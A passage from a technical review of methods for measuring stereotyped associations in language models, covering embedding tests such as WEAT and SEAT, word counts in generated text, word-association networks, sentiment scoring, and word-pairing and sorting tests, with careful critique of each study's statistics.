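A generative model predicts only the next token, so it can't fill in a blank at the start of a sentence. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) adapts the score by putting a neutral word where the blank would be. In the earlier example, a tester could compare the probability of "wedding" after "On Saturday Julia went to the" with its probability after "On Saturday someone went to the" to see whether Julia's name raises or lowers it. When the tester then compares Julia with Ben, the baseline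 is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves the ratio of the probability of "wedding" with Julia's name to its probability with Ben's.

### Choosing a layer, a token and a template

To get vectors from a generative model, a tester has to choose which layer to read. The Llama and Mistral models in one recent study, for example, have 32 layers. SEAT studies usually read the last layer, but a generative model's training prepares that layer to predict the next token rather than summarise the text so far. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison on 32 tasks in which intermediate layers often did better than the final one.

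The input to a language model's first layer is a fixed vector for each token, whatever the sentence. WEAT could be applied to these vectors almost unchanged, but it would miss everything the model does with the word afterwards. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis because they tend to reflect the word's form more than its meaning in context.

Models often split a name into pieces, called tokens. If a generative model splits "Latisha" into "Lat" and "isha", it computes the vector for "Lat" before it processes the rest of the name. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of token matters. They used WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words to find a direction for pleasantness in each model's vectors, then compared other words' positions along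 it with people's ratings. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.41 using the first token of each word, 0.79 using the average of all its tokens, and 0.86 using the last token. The last token also gave the highest correlation in the other three models they tested.

Other studies reach different conclusions. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gave the most consistent results across models and eight templates. Husse and Spitz found that the choice made no apparent difference to the biases they detected. For whole sentences, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the last token's vector gets much worse as the text gets longer, while the average over all tokens is more stable.

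In a generative model, the tester has to put any context before the word being tested. In "Julia is here", the model computes the vector for "Julia" before it reaches "is here", so changing the end of the sentence has no effect on that vector. *Where meaning lives* (2026) puts the context first with the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and compares the result with the word on its own and with an average over real sentences.

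These choices give a tester many ways to compute a score, and there is no agreed standard. A study that reports only the method that produced the largest effect would be hard to interpret.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

Even with the right layer and token, cosine similarity can be a poor guide to meaning. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2. Nearly all of GPT-2's vectors point in almost the same direction.

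Cosine similarity can be misleading when all the vectors share a large component. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unrelated, with a cosine of 0, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are opposite, with a cosine of −1. If every vector gains a third number, 10, the unrelated pair has a cosine of 0.990 and the opposite pair 0.980, a difference of only 0.010. If the third number is then changed to 8 in one vector of the unrelated pair, their cosine falls to 0.987. The score has moved almost a third of the way towards "opposite", although their meaning hasn't changed.

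WEAT's effect size doesn't reveal the problem, because tiny differences can produce a large score whether they come from meaning or from the shared component.

Ono and colleagues correct for the cone by whitening, which subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. For GPT-2, this raised the correlation between cosine similarity and people's judgements of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one standard list. GPT-2's score for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05, which suggests that the negative CEAT score for the same test may also have come from the geometry.

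Across seven models and ten tests, whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of 70 cases. Twelve results lost significance and ten gained it. Eight of the twelve that lost it were race tests, including all three of BERT's. The cone can therefore exaggerate an association as well as hide one, so an uncorrected score can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on the association's strength.

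Whitening doesn't show which score is right. It also removed significant results from word2vec, whose vectors barely formed a cone to begin with, and it made BERT's similarity scores for whole sentences match human judgments slightly less well.

### Tests on recent generative models

Researchers still run SEAT on newer models. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) applies SEAT to the models' final layer as a comparison for another method. Its version takes the difference between the two groups' mean associations but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its scores are not effect sizes and can't be compared with those of May and colleagues.

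In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) use final-layer vectors from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to test whether further training has made a model more biased. They argue that ordinary SEAT scores from before and after the training aren't comparable, because training can stretch the space of vectors as well as change particular associations. They instead describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed reference sentences, and track how far each group moves towards positive or negative statements.

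The new method was tested on models trained on deliberately harmful examples, and the models' output was used to decide which had become more biased. On one benchmark with Llama, SEAT ranked a more biased case above a less biased one 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the new method and 50% for guessing. The new method needs an earlier or related model for comparison, so it can't measure how biased a single model is on its own. It also doesn't reliably identify which groups the change in bias affects.

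Zhang and colleagues use their pleasantness direction rather than cosine similarity because of the narrow cone. They gave four models descriptions of a person with twelve social labels, such as race, age and religion, and read the vector for "person". If changing the labels moves that vector along the pleasantness direction, the model associates the groups with different degrees of pleasantness. They then told the models to review their answers for bias and measured again. The spread between descriptions fell by an average of 73% in Mistral and 88% in Llama-3.1, and the change appeared in the middle and later layers. But for some categories, the gap between groups grew.

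Reflection may not have caused all of the overall fall. By the second measurement, every description came after the same kind of instruction and an earlier exchange, and this longer shared context could make the vectors more alike. The rise in some categories is harder to explain this way.

### Substitute embedding models

Guo and Caliskan had academic access to GPT-3 in 2020 but couldn't run CEAT on it because OpenAI didn't provide the model's internal vectors. Some companies that keep these vectors private offer a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Researchers can run WEAT on that model instead.

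*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests how chat models respond to job advertisements, then runs WEAT on embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Advertisements with communal language were closer to female terms, and those with agentic language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, were closer to male terms. The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45. The study describes this as indirect evidence because the embedding models are not the chat models that made the decisions. The chat models' weights were public, so the researchers could have tested their vectors directly.

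A WEAT score from an embedding model can't show whether the same company's chat model has the same association, whether alignment training changed that association, or whether the association influenced a decision. The two models may have learned from similar text, and may even have been built from the same base model. But they have different weights and were trained differently, and a developer has no reason to give an embedding model a chat model's alignment training.

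Training can greatly affect the results, as Ono and colleagues found when they compared RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with a model that had the same architecture but was trained to produce good embeddings. Before whitening, only the embedding model showed a significant association between instruments and pleasantness, with a score of 1.47. After whitening, its score was 0.15, and only the original RoBERTa had a significant result. If results for instruments and weapons can differ between two such similar models, an embedding model's results are weak evidence about a chat model's social stereotypes. A tester without access to the vectors can still study what the model writes, and Lin and Li report that prompt-based tests have predicted behaviour on particular tasks better than vector-based ones.

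## How are associations measured in the text a model writes?

The simplest way to measure associations in a model's output is to count how often other words appear near the words for each group. Researchers can also train new word vectors on the output and run WEAT on them, or use software to analyze how whole answers describe each group.

### Counting nearby words

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, scored each word in a text by comparing how often it appears near female words, such as "she" and "mother", and near male words:

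$$\text{bias}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid f)}{P(w\mid m)}$$

In the simplest version, P(w | g) is the number of times the word w appears within ten words on either side of group g's words, divided by the number of times the text mentions the group. A positive score means that the word is more strongly associated with the female group.

The division matters because texts rarely mention men and women equally often. For example, a model's stories might contain 400 female words and 1,000 male words, with "office" appearing 40 times near the female words and 60 times near the male ones.

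| | Female words | Male words | Log of female / male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times "office" appears nearby | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |
| Rate per mention of the group | 10% | 6% | 0.51 |

The raw count links offices to men, but the rate links them to women. Both are correct. More men than women appear near offices in the stories, but a mention of a woman is more likely than a mention of a man to have an office nearby.

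Bordia and Bowman's printed formula corrects twice for unequal mentions of the groups. It starts with the word's share of all the words near group g, which already corrects for them, and then divides by the group's share of the whole text. In the example, the second step would raise the score from 0.51 to about 1.43. Later studies omit this division.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (Qian, Muaz and colleagues, 2019) reports scores based on both the raw count and the rate per mention, and includes a case where the two moved in opposite directions. The researchers trained a small language model on Daily Mail articles, generated 10,000 documents of 500 words each, and averaged the size of the log ratio over gender-neutral words. They then applied Bordia and Bowman's method for reducing bias, which weakens the gender component of the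 model's word vectors. The raw-count score improved from 0.531 to 0.381, but the per-mention score worsened from 0.282 to 0.329. The ratio of male to female words fell from 1.42 to 1.03, so the raw-count score probably improved because the model mentioned the two groups more equally.

Small counts can also distort the score. A word that appears three times near gendered words can't be split evenly between the two groups, and even a 2–1 split gives a score of 0.69 in one direction or the other (if the text mentions both groups equally). Qian and colleagues therefore counted only words that appeared near gendered words more than 20 times.

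Bordia and Bowman trained models on three bodies of text and generated a million tokens from each model. The average size of the score was lower in the output than in the training text (for example, 0.51 against 0.72 for news articles). Qian and colleagues found the opposite with their Daily Mail model, whose score per mention rose from 0.213 in the training text to 0.282 in the output. These small networks predate today's chat models, so the results are useful mainly for illustrating the method. Bordia and Bowman thought it highly likely that models that did well on their measure still had bias it couldn't detect.

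### The HELM version

HELM, a large set of tests for language models that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced, counts over whole outputs instead of a window. For a term such as "mathematician", it takes every output that contains the term and counts the words for each group anywhere in them. It then turns the counts into shares and compares them with equal shares:

$$\text{score}^t=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\frac{C^t(i)}{\sum_j C^t(j)}-\frac{1}{k}\right|$$

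Here C<sup>t</sup>(i) is the count for group i in outputs that contain term t, and k is the number of groups. If the outputs about mathematicians contain 60 male words and 40 female words, the score is 0.10. The maximum for two groups is 0.50. HELM averages the scores over a list of terms. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness tests, includes the same measure.

The score uses raw counts, so a model that uses male words 1.5 times as often everywhere would score 0.10 even for a term with no link to gender. HELM also reports the balance of group words over all outputs, which helps to identify such cases. The score has no sign, so a model that writes about male mathematicians and female nurses can get the same average as one that makes both male. The list of professions also includes "actress", "housewife", "nun" and "congressman", so a model's bias score rises when it calls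 an actress "she".

For race, HELM counts surnames from lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people. It has no list for Black people, so it can't detect any association with them.

### What counts leave out

Counting words ignores what the sentence means. "She is not emotional" links "she" with "emotional" as much as "she is emotional" does. When an essay quotes a sexist remark to attack it, each repetition of the stereotype adds to the count, as do ironic uses. A ten-word window also picks up descriptions of other people, and HELM's count, which covers the whole output, picks up more. In a long story about a female mathematician with a father and three brothers, most of the gendered words could be male.

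The results depend on how the tester gets the text. A model may give "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% at some point in a sentence. Random draws will produce roughly that mix, but software that always picks the most likely token will write "he" every time, making a mild preference look like a rule. The prompts matter too, because they determine what the model writes about. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) tried to count neighbouring words in HolisticBias, a collection of short template sentences that name a social group and contain little else, and found no statistically valid associations.

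### Training vectors on the output

Unlike counts, word vectors can link words that seldom appear together, so some researchers train new vectors on the text they want to study and run WEAT on them. The result depends on both the text and the program that makes the vectors. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) compared four such programs, using texts in seven languages, and found that they could produce very different biases. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022), a study of news media, acknowledges that this approach can't give an exact WEAT value for a body of text, but uses it to compare liberal and conservative texts. The equivalent for a generative model would be to compare its output with human writing on the same subjects, using the same program and settings for both.

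Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, used this method together with word counts to study whether AI suggestions make students' writing more biased. The 231 students wrote German reviews of business plans. In a university class, 52 of them received advice on features such as sentence length. The other 179 reviewed a plan about ski instruction online; 40 had no help, 50 saw suggested sentences from GPT-2, 44 from GPT-3 and 45 from GPT-3.5. Wambsganss and colleagues had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on 11,925 student reviews. Students could accept or reject each suggestion.

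The reviews showed no significant difference in gender bias between the online groups. Their average scores on a version of Bordia and Bowman's measure, where positive numbers indicate a male lean, ranged from −0.099 with GPT-2 to 0.115 with GPT-3. WEAT also found no significant bias in word vectors trained on the models' suggestions. But in the adapted GPT-2 model's own word vectors, WEAT found an association between men's names and career words, with an effect size of 1.57. Wambsganss and colleagues conclude that the bias in the model did not reach its suggestions or the students.

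This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Scores varied so much between reviews (standard deviation about 0.5) that, with groups this small, the study would have missed a real difference of 0.2 about half the time. A difference of that size means words appear about 22% more often near one gender's words. Each review's score also averages positive and negative word scores, so a review that links careers to men and families to women can score near zero. Bordia and Bowman averaged the absolute values of the word scores to avoid this.

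The GPT-2 result is uncertain too. SEAT gave an effect size of 0.021 for the same names and career and family words. Wambsganss and colleagues call the 1.57 a notable bias in one place but report no significant bias in the model's vectors in another. They also acknowledge that ski instruction is a neutral subject that gives gender bias little opportunity to show up.

Vectors also need far more text than a study like this produces. There is no fixed minimum, because the amount needed depends on how often each test word appears and in how many different contexts. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) ran WEAT on vectors from two collections, one of about 17 million tokens and the other of about 976 million. The suggestions in the German study averaged 13 to 15 words, so even 10,000 of them would come to less than 1% of the smaller collection. Reaching 17 million words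 would take more than 100,000 stories of 150 words each. With less text, the vector for a name or a word like "poetry" may depend on a handful of sentences, and a word's frequency can also distort the score.

Training vectors may still fail to distinguish a text that rejects a stereotype from one that repeats it, because the program learns from neighbouring words and both texts can bring the same words together. More output helps only if it is varied. A hundred thousand stories from one prompt, or from settings that make the model repeat itself, may contain many examples of "office" in nearly the same sentence.

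### Finding associations without a list

Counts and WEAT usually start from associations the tester already suspects. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, instead had models write stories and used another model to find out what the characters were like. A typical prompt asks for a story of up to ten sentences about John at a school. The prompts vary the character's gender, race or religion across 87 locations, and a story can have two characters from different groups. These variations give 29,580 stories for each model and type of prompt.

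The analysis has four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, lists the main characteristics of each character and splits compound descriptions into single ones.
2. Software merges descriptions with similar meanings, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter".
3. A score and a statistical test select the descriptions that are more common for some groups than others.
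4. Qwen3-32B removes descriptions that are true by definition, such as "female" for women.

The score for description Y and group A is

$$S(Y,A)=\frac{n_A(Y)-\min_B n_B(Y)}{N_A}$$

where n<sub>A</sub>(Y) is the number of A's characters with that description, N<sub>A</sub> is the number of A's characters, and the minimum is the count for whichever other group has it least often. Negative scores count as zero. Pan and colleagues keep a description if its score is above zero and the test gives a p-value below 0.05.

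They take a high score to mean that the description is much more common for A than for any other group, but the formula doesn't measure that. Suppose "nervous" describes 60 of 1,000 White characters, 50 of 1,000 Asian, 40 of 1,000 Black and 20 of 1,000 Middle Eastern ones. The scores are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0, so "nervous" can count as an association for three of the four groups. Something similar seems to happen in the results, where "anxious" in legal and political settings is one of the strongest associations for both White and Asian characters.

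The method found associations a tester might not have listed, such as Black characters with entrepreneurship and Asian characters with medical jobs. In two-character stories by Llama-3.2-3B, women in healthcare settings tended to experience anxiety, while men supported a friend. The number of associations varied with the model: 277 for women and 167 for men with Llama-3.2-3B, 306 and 174 with Llama-3.2-11B, and 458 and 408 with Qwen3-8B.

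It also varied with the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B's stories were mostly cheerful, so Pan and colleagues tried asking for a mixture of good and bad events, or for difficulties and conflict:

| Characters | Ordinary prompt | Good and bad events | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 277 | 423 | 524 |
| Men | 167 | 251 | 329 |
| Asian | 684 | 651 | 674 |
| Black | 590 | 591 | 632 |
| Middle Eastern | 655 | 634 | 643 |
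| White | 630 | 701 | 690 |

The negative prompt produced the most associations for women, men and Black characters, but not for the other three groups in the table, although Pan and colleagues say it did so consistently. It changed the content of the associations more clearly than their number. For example, Asian characters more often struggled to communicate. These results show which stereotypes the model uses when given a negative prompt, but not how often they would appear in ordinary stories.

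A model that reads the whole story should handle negation better than a word count does. In a check of 50 stories, the extracted descriptions had a precision of 93% and a recall of 99%. However, all of those stories came from Llama-3.2-3B, and the overall figures don't show how well the method handles irony or quotation. The reader model may also have its own stereotypes and describe the same behaviour differently in a man and a woman. Stories that criticise prejudice remain a problem even when the reader model interprets them correctly. If a story is about a Black character who faces unfair suspicion, the method records "experiences racial scrutiny" as an association with Black people, although the story may criticise that suspicion.

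### Networks of free associations

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used a simpler task with a long history in psychology. A person or a model is given a cue word and asked for the first three words that come to mind. They used existing answers to about 12,000 cues from people and from three models (Mistral, Llama3 and Anthropic's Haiku). Each cue was repeated 100 times, which gave roughly three million answers per model. Because the people and the models did the same task, their results are easier to compare than those of WEAT and the IAT.

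They turned each set of answers into a network that links each cue to its answers, with stronger links for more frequent answers. To measure an association, they gave one word some "activation" and let it spread. Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units of activation and has links to "mother" (strength 30) and "nurse" (strength 20). It keeps half of its units and divides the other half in proportion to the links, so "mother" gets 30 and "nurse" gets 20. These words then keep half and pass on half. The process runs for a set number of rounds, once starting from "woman" and once from "man". A word that ends with more activation from "woman" than from "man" has a stronger association with women, even if it was never a direct answer to "woman".

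For gender, Abramski and colleagues compared five pairs of words, such as "mother" and "father", on a fixed list of 50 stereotypical adjectives. All three models showed significant stereotypes, but people showed the strongest and Mistral the weakest. For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they instead used people's ratings of how positive words are, across the whole network. The three models associated "muslim" with more positive words than people did. The models also showed differences between sexual orientations, while people showed almost none. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases, though the study doesn't test this.

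Researchers can use the network to see how an association arises. In the human network, the path from "feminine" to "forceful" was longer than the path to "compassionate" and went through words about sex. But each spelling has only one place in the network, so activation from "straight", one of the words for sexual orientation, can also spread to words about lines and roads.

Researchers also have to choose between two standard ways to correct for common words collecting more activation. In one test, the first correction implied that people felt both more joy and more sadness towards Republicans than towards Democrats. Abramski and colleagues chose the other because its results fitted a theory of opposite emotions. Their choice may be right, but the results can't then count as independent support for that theory.

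Single words contain no negation or irony, but they can still be ambiguous. If a model answers "african" with "slavery" or "racism", the score for "african" falls, as it would with an insult. The task is also far from ordinary use, and Abramski and colleagues say it is uncertain how well word-association networks predict behaviour in areas like recruitment.

### Scoring the tone of an answer

Some tests score how positive a whole answer is, instead of looking at particular words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, changed a country, occupation or gender in a prompt and measured whether the tone of the continuation changed. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, applied a similar idea to race. They wrote 14 requests, such as "Describe a brave leader", each in eight versions that named a racial or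 ethnic group and one that didn't. They sent each of the 126 prompts once to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and a Microsoft tool scored the 378 answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

The average was highest for European subjects, at 0.60, and lowest for Middle Eastern ones, at 0.27. The differences between groups were barely significant in the main analysis (p = 0.042), and not significant when Guidetti and Ryan repeated the analysis with ranks instead of scores (p = 0.145). No pair of groups differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The prompts that named no group averaged 0.35, below six of the eight groups, so the results don't show that naming a minority generally makes the answer more negative.

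Guidetti and Ryan point out that tone is a poor guide to attitude. An admiring account of an Indigenous Australian leader may mention dispossession and violence, and a sentiment tool may score it as negative because of the subject. A patronising answer, on the other hand, can be full of praise, and the reference letter that called Kelly a pleasure to work with would score well.

Because the study collected only one answer per prompt, it also can't separate differences between groups from randomness in the model's output. Guidetti and Ryan recommend collecting at least ten answers to each question and using an analysis that accounts for the same 14 requests recurring for every group.

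## What does asking a model to pair words with groups measure?

A word-pairing test measures which of two groups a model picks for each word when the prompt requires a choice but gives no reason to prefer either group. The test needs far less model output than counting words in stories does, but the reason for a model's choices is hard to determine. The model may favour the stereotype in everything it writes, or it may have learned the stereotype from its training text and treat the prompt as a request for it.

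### The LLM Word Association Test

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version of the LLM Word Association Test. The model chooses between two labels, which may be first names (Julia and Ben), family roles (daughter and son) or words for the groups themselves (black and white). The prompt asks for no other text.

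Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from existing IATs: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health (which includes age and weight). For each run, a program draws one label for each group and shuffles both the labels and the words, so that a tendency such as favouring the first label doesn't consistently favour one group.

The main tests, run in spring 2024, covered eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model took each test 50 times in four versions, three with different wordings of the instruction and one with synonyms for the attribute words, for a total of 33,600 prompts.

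### Scoring an answer by hand

Bai and colleagues print one of GPT-4's answers to the test on gender and science, in which the labels were "girl" and "boy":

| | Girl | Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | English, humanities, music, arts, literature | philosophy, history |
| Sciences | biology, chemistry | physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology |

GPT-4 gave five of the seven humanities to the girl and five of the seven sciences to the boy, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (Bai and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 being 250% more likely to associate science with boys. Five is 2.5 times two, which is 150% more.)

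The general formula in the paper doesn't quite match this calculation. For two labels, $s_a$ and $s_b$, and the attribute lists that go with them in the stereotype, $X_a$ and $X_b$, it is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

where $N(s,X)$ is the number of words from list $X$ that the model paired with label $s$. The denominators count the words that each *label* received. But the worked example with Julia and Ben, which comes to 0.29, divides by the number of words in each *attribute list*.

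In that example, Julia receives four words (three wedding words and one office word) and Ben receives ten, so the printed formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The choice makes no difference for GPT-4's science answer, because the girl and the boy got seven words each.

The two calculations are closely related. If each attribute list has $n$ words and the labels receive $j$ and $k$ words, then

$$\text{score by label}=\text{score by attribute}\times\frac{n^2}{jk}$$

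Since $j$ and $k$ add up to $2n$, their product is never larger than $n^2$, so the score by label is always at least as far from zero as the score by attribute. The gap is widest when the model uses one label for nearly everything. Suppose the model gives Julia one wedding word and Ben the other thirteen words. Dividing by label gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, and dividing by attribute gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14. If the model gives Ben all fourteen, the printed formula divides zero by zero, while the attribute version gives 0. Later researchers have used both methods, so comparing their averages is risky.

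### What the eight models did

Across all models and versions, Bai and colleagues report bias in 19 of the 21 tests, all but those with Asian and Hispanic names. Not all 19 confirm a stereotype, because they include the test on sexual orientation, in which the models tended to give the positive words to gay people. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues count the four versions separately and find a consistent stereotype in 15 tests for each of three versions and in 17 for the fourth.

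The strength varied enormously between tests and models. These are some of the scores from the first version:

| Labels and attributes | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" / "white", negative and positive words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Black / white Americans' surnames, negative and positive words | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
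| "Black" / "white", guilt and innocence | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.02 | – | 0.49 |
| Women / men, home and career | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Women / men, humanities and science | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Old / young, negative and positive words | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gay / straight, negative and positive words | −0.13 | 0.02 | – | – | −0.12 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile if both measure attitudes to race. With the words "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired nearly every negative word with "black". With surnames such as Washington and Miller, it showed no preference. The main text mentions a small bias against African names, but the average over the eight models was slightly below zero in all four versions.

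One explanation is that the models read "black" and "white" as colours, and "black" has gloomy associations in English that have nothing to do with people. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested this by comparing a model before and after alignment training. The model paired "black" with negative words 64.1% of the time before training and 91.4% afterwards, where 50% would be neutral. When the prompts included names associated with race, aligned models did so only 38.5% of the time. The study suggests that alignment makes a model less likely to interpret an ambiguous prompt as being about race, so the model doesn't apply whatever caution it has learned about race.

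Colour can't account for every pairing. GPT-4 almost always paired "black" with "convict" and "white" with "acquitted", and the colours themselves have little connection to those words. The surnames are also a weak signal of race. Many white Americans are called Johnson, one of the names on the Black list, so a model could have learned a strong racial stereotype and still not apply it to these surnames.

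Larger models tended to score higher. The three Llama 2 models averaged 0.03, 0.13 and 0.25, from smallest to largest, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, at 0.41. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment may have erased some associations from small models but not from larger ones. But random answers also average zero, so a small model may score low because it does the task badly.

According to the paper, the models refused none of the pairing prompts. But the supplement's table for the first version has eight blank cells out of 168, and a note there explains that blanks are refusals. All eight are for Llama 2 models, and three of the blanks are in the test on sexual orientation. The GPT and Claude models have a score in every cell.

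GPT-4 made biased pairings even though it did very well on existing bias benchmarks. On one set of questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate its own pairings, it flagged about 3% of the answers on "black" and "white" and none in most of the other tests. An instruction to treat all groups equally reduced the bias but didn't remove it, lowering GPT-4's average score from 0.40 to 0.24.

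### Agreement with word vectors

The pairing test would be a convenient substitute for WEAT if its scores matched what WEAT finds in a model's vectors. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairing scores with WEAT results from two other OpenAI models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's vectors. They placed each word in a fragment of the pairing test's prompt before reading its vector.

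Across individual prompts, the correlation between the pairing score and the WEAT score was 0.36, so a straight-line fit on one would account for only about 13% of the variation in the other. When Bai and colleagues averaged the prompts for each stereotype, which evens out the randomness in single answers, the correlation was 0.72, or about 52% of the variation. The WEAT score is therefore a fair guide to which stereotypes GPT-4 follows most, but it doesn't predict the model's answer to a given prompt well.

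Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the embedding models had the same training data as GPT-4. They also tried Llama 3 8B, whose own vectors they could read, and found almost no significant correlation across individual prompts. When they averaged the scores by stereotype, the correlation was 0.73 in layer 13 but 0.30, which is not significant, in the last of the 32 layers. With only 21 stereotypes, the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. So in the one case where both scores came from the same model, they agreed less reliably than GPT-4's answers did with another model's vectors. This was a much smaller experiment, though, with ten prompts for each stereotype.

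### Reasoning on and off

GPT-4 and other models of its time wrote their pairings immediately. Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning first. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones tested what difference this makes. They used the 15 stereotypes that had given consistent results in Bai and colleagues' study, ran each test 50 times per condition, and scored the results by attribute.

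| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the scores of the Claude and GPT models by more than two thirds and made almost no difference to those of Gemini and Llama. The comparisons aren't equally well controlled. Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on and off, but the GPT row compares two separate models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no such setting, so Apsel and Jones prompted it to think step by step.

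Without reasoning, models show little sign of progress since 2024. On the same 15 tests, Claude 3 Opus scored an average of 0.58 in the first version of Bai and colleagues' study, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59.

The effect of reasoning also varied by stereotype. It was largest for race and guilt, smaller for gender and career, and absent for light and dark skin. Apsel and Jones point out that "light" and "dark" have good and bad associations in ordinary use, whereas "black" and "white" next to words about crime leave little doubt that the subject is race. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when it leads the model to identify a sensitive subject.

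A further experiment supports that idea. Some words sound neutral but usually appear with positive words, as in "restore peace" or "restore health", or with negative ones, as in "cause damage" or "cause illness". Apsel and Jones had the same models pair four words of each kind with clearly positive and negative words. Without reasoning, the models showed a bias in the expected direction, and reasoning did not significantly change it for any of them. This suggests that reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. More likely, the GPT and Claude models apply values from their alignment training when they reason. Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the reasoning itself, so they can't say whether those values shape the answer from the start or correct it at the end.

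A low score on the pairing test is therefore ambiguous, because a model can score zero by labelling at random, by giving every word to Ben, or by identifying the task as one about stereotypes and splitting each list evenly. The even split shows that the model can avoid a stereotype when it detects one, but not what it would write in a story where nothing drew attention to gender. Apsel and Jones accept that the reasoning models may be less biased or may only score lower on this task.

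### A sorting task with right answers

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) stays closer to the original IAT. The model is given one word at a time and chooses between two combined categories. In the stereotyped half of the test, the choice might be between "male or career" and "female or family", and in the reversed half, between "male or family" and "female or career". "Office" belongs with whichever option contains "career", so every question has a right answer, unlike in the pairing test.

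The measure is how much worse the model sorts when the categories go against the stereotype:

$$\Delta P=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{stereotyped half})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{reversed half})$$

Cohen and Kincaid call this interference. They calculate it only from valid answers, so that a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. Each half had 80 words.

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
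|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

An interference of 0.086 equals about seven extra mistakes in 80 words. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.026 to 0.173, or about two to fourteen mistakes, because each model did each half only once. When Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels for the two halves, the estimate fell to about 0.004, so the result for Claude is unlikely to be an accident of the words. GPT-5's intervals include zero in both tests. It also gave no valid answer for five of the 80 words in every half, and the calculation excludes those words.

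These numbers aren't comparable to pairing scores, because a model can follow the stereotype in the pairing test without breaking any instruction, whereas following it here means getting an easy question wrong. A model could score close to 1 when asked to pair men and women with career and family words, and still sort every word correctly when told which category is which.

That makes GPT-5's result difficult to interpret. The IAT measures delay, but Cohen and Kincaid analyse only the final choices. A capable model that reads and applies the rule will show no interference, whether or not it associates men with careers. Cohen and Kincaid say that a lack of interference does not prove neutrality or fairness. Claude Sonnet 4's result is more informative, because something pulled the model towards the stereotype in a task where the stereotype was no help. The models ran at their default settings,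 so part of the difference between them may come from whether they reasoned before answering.

### Other groups and languages

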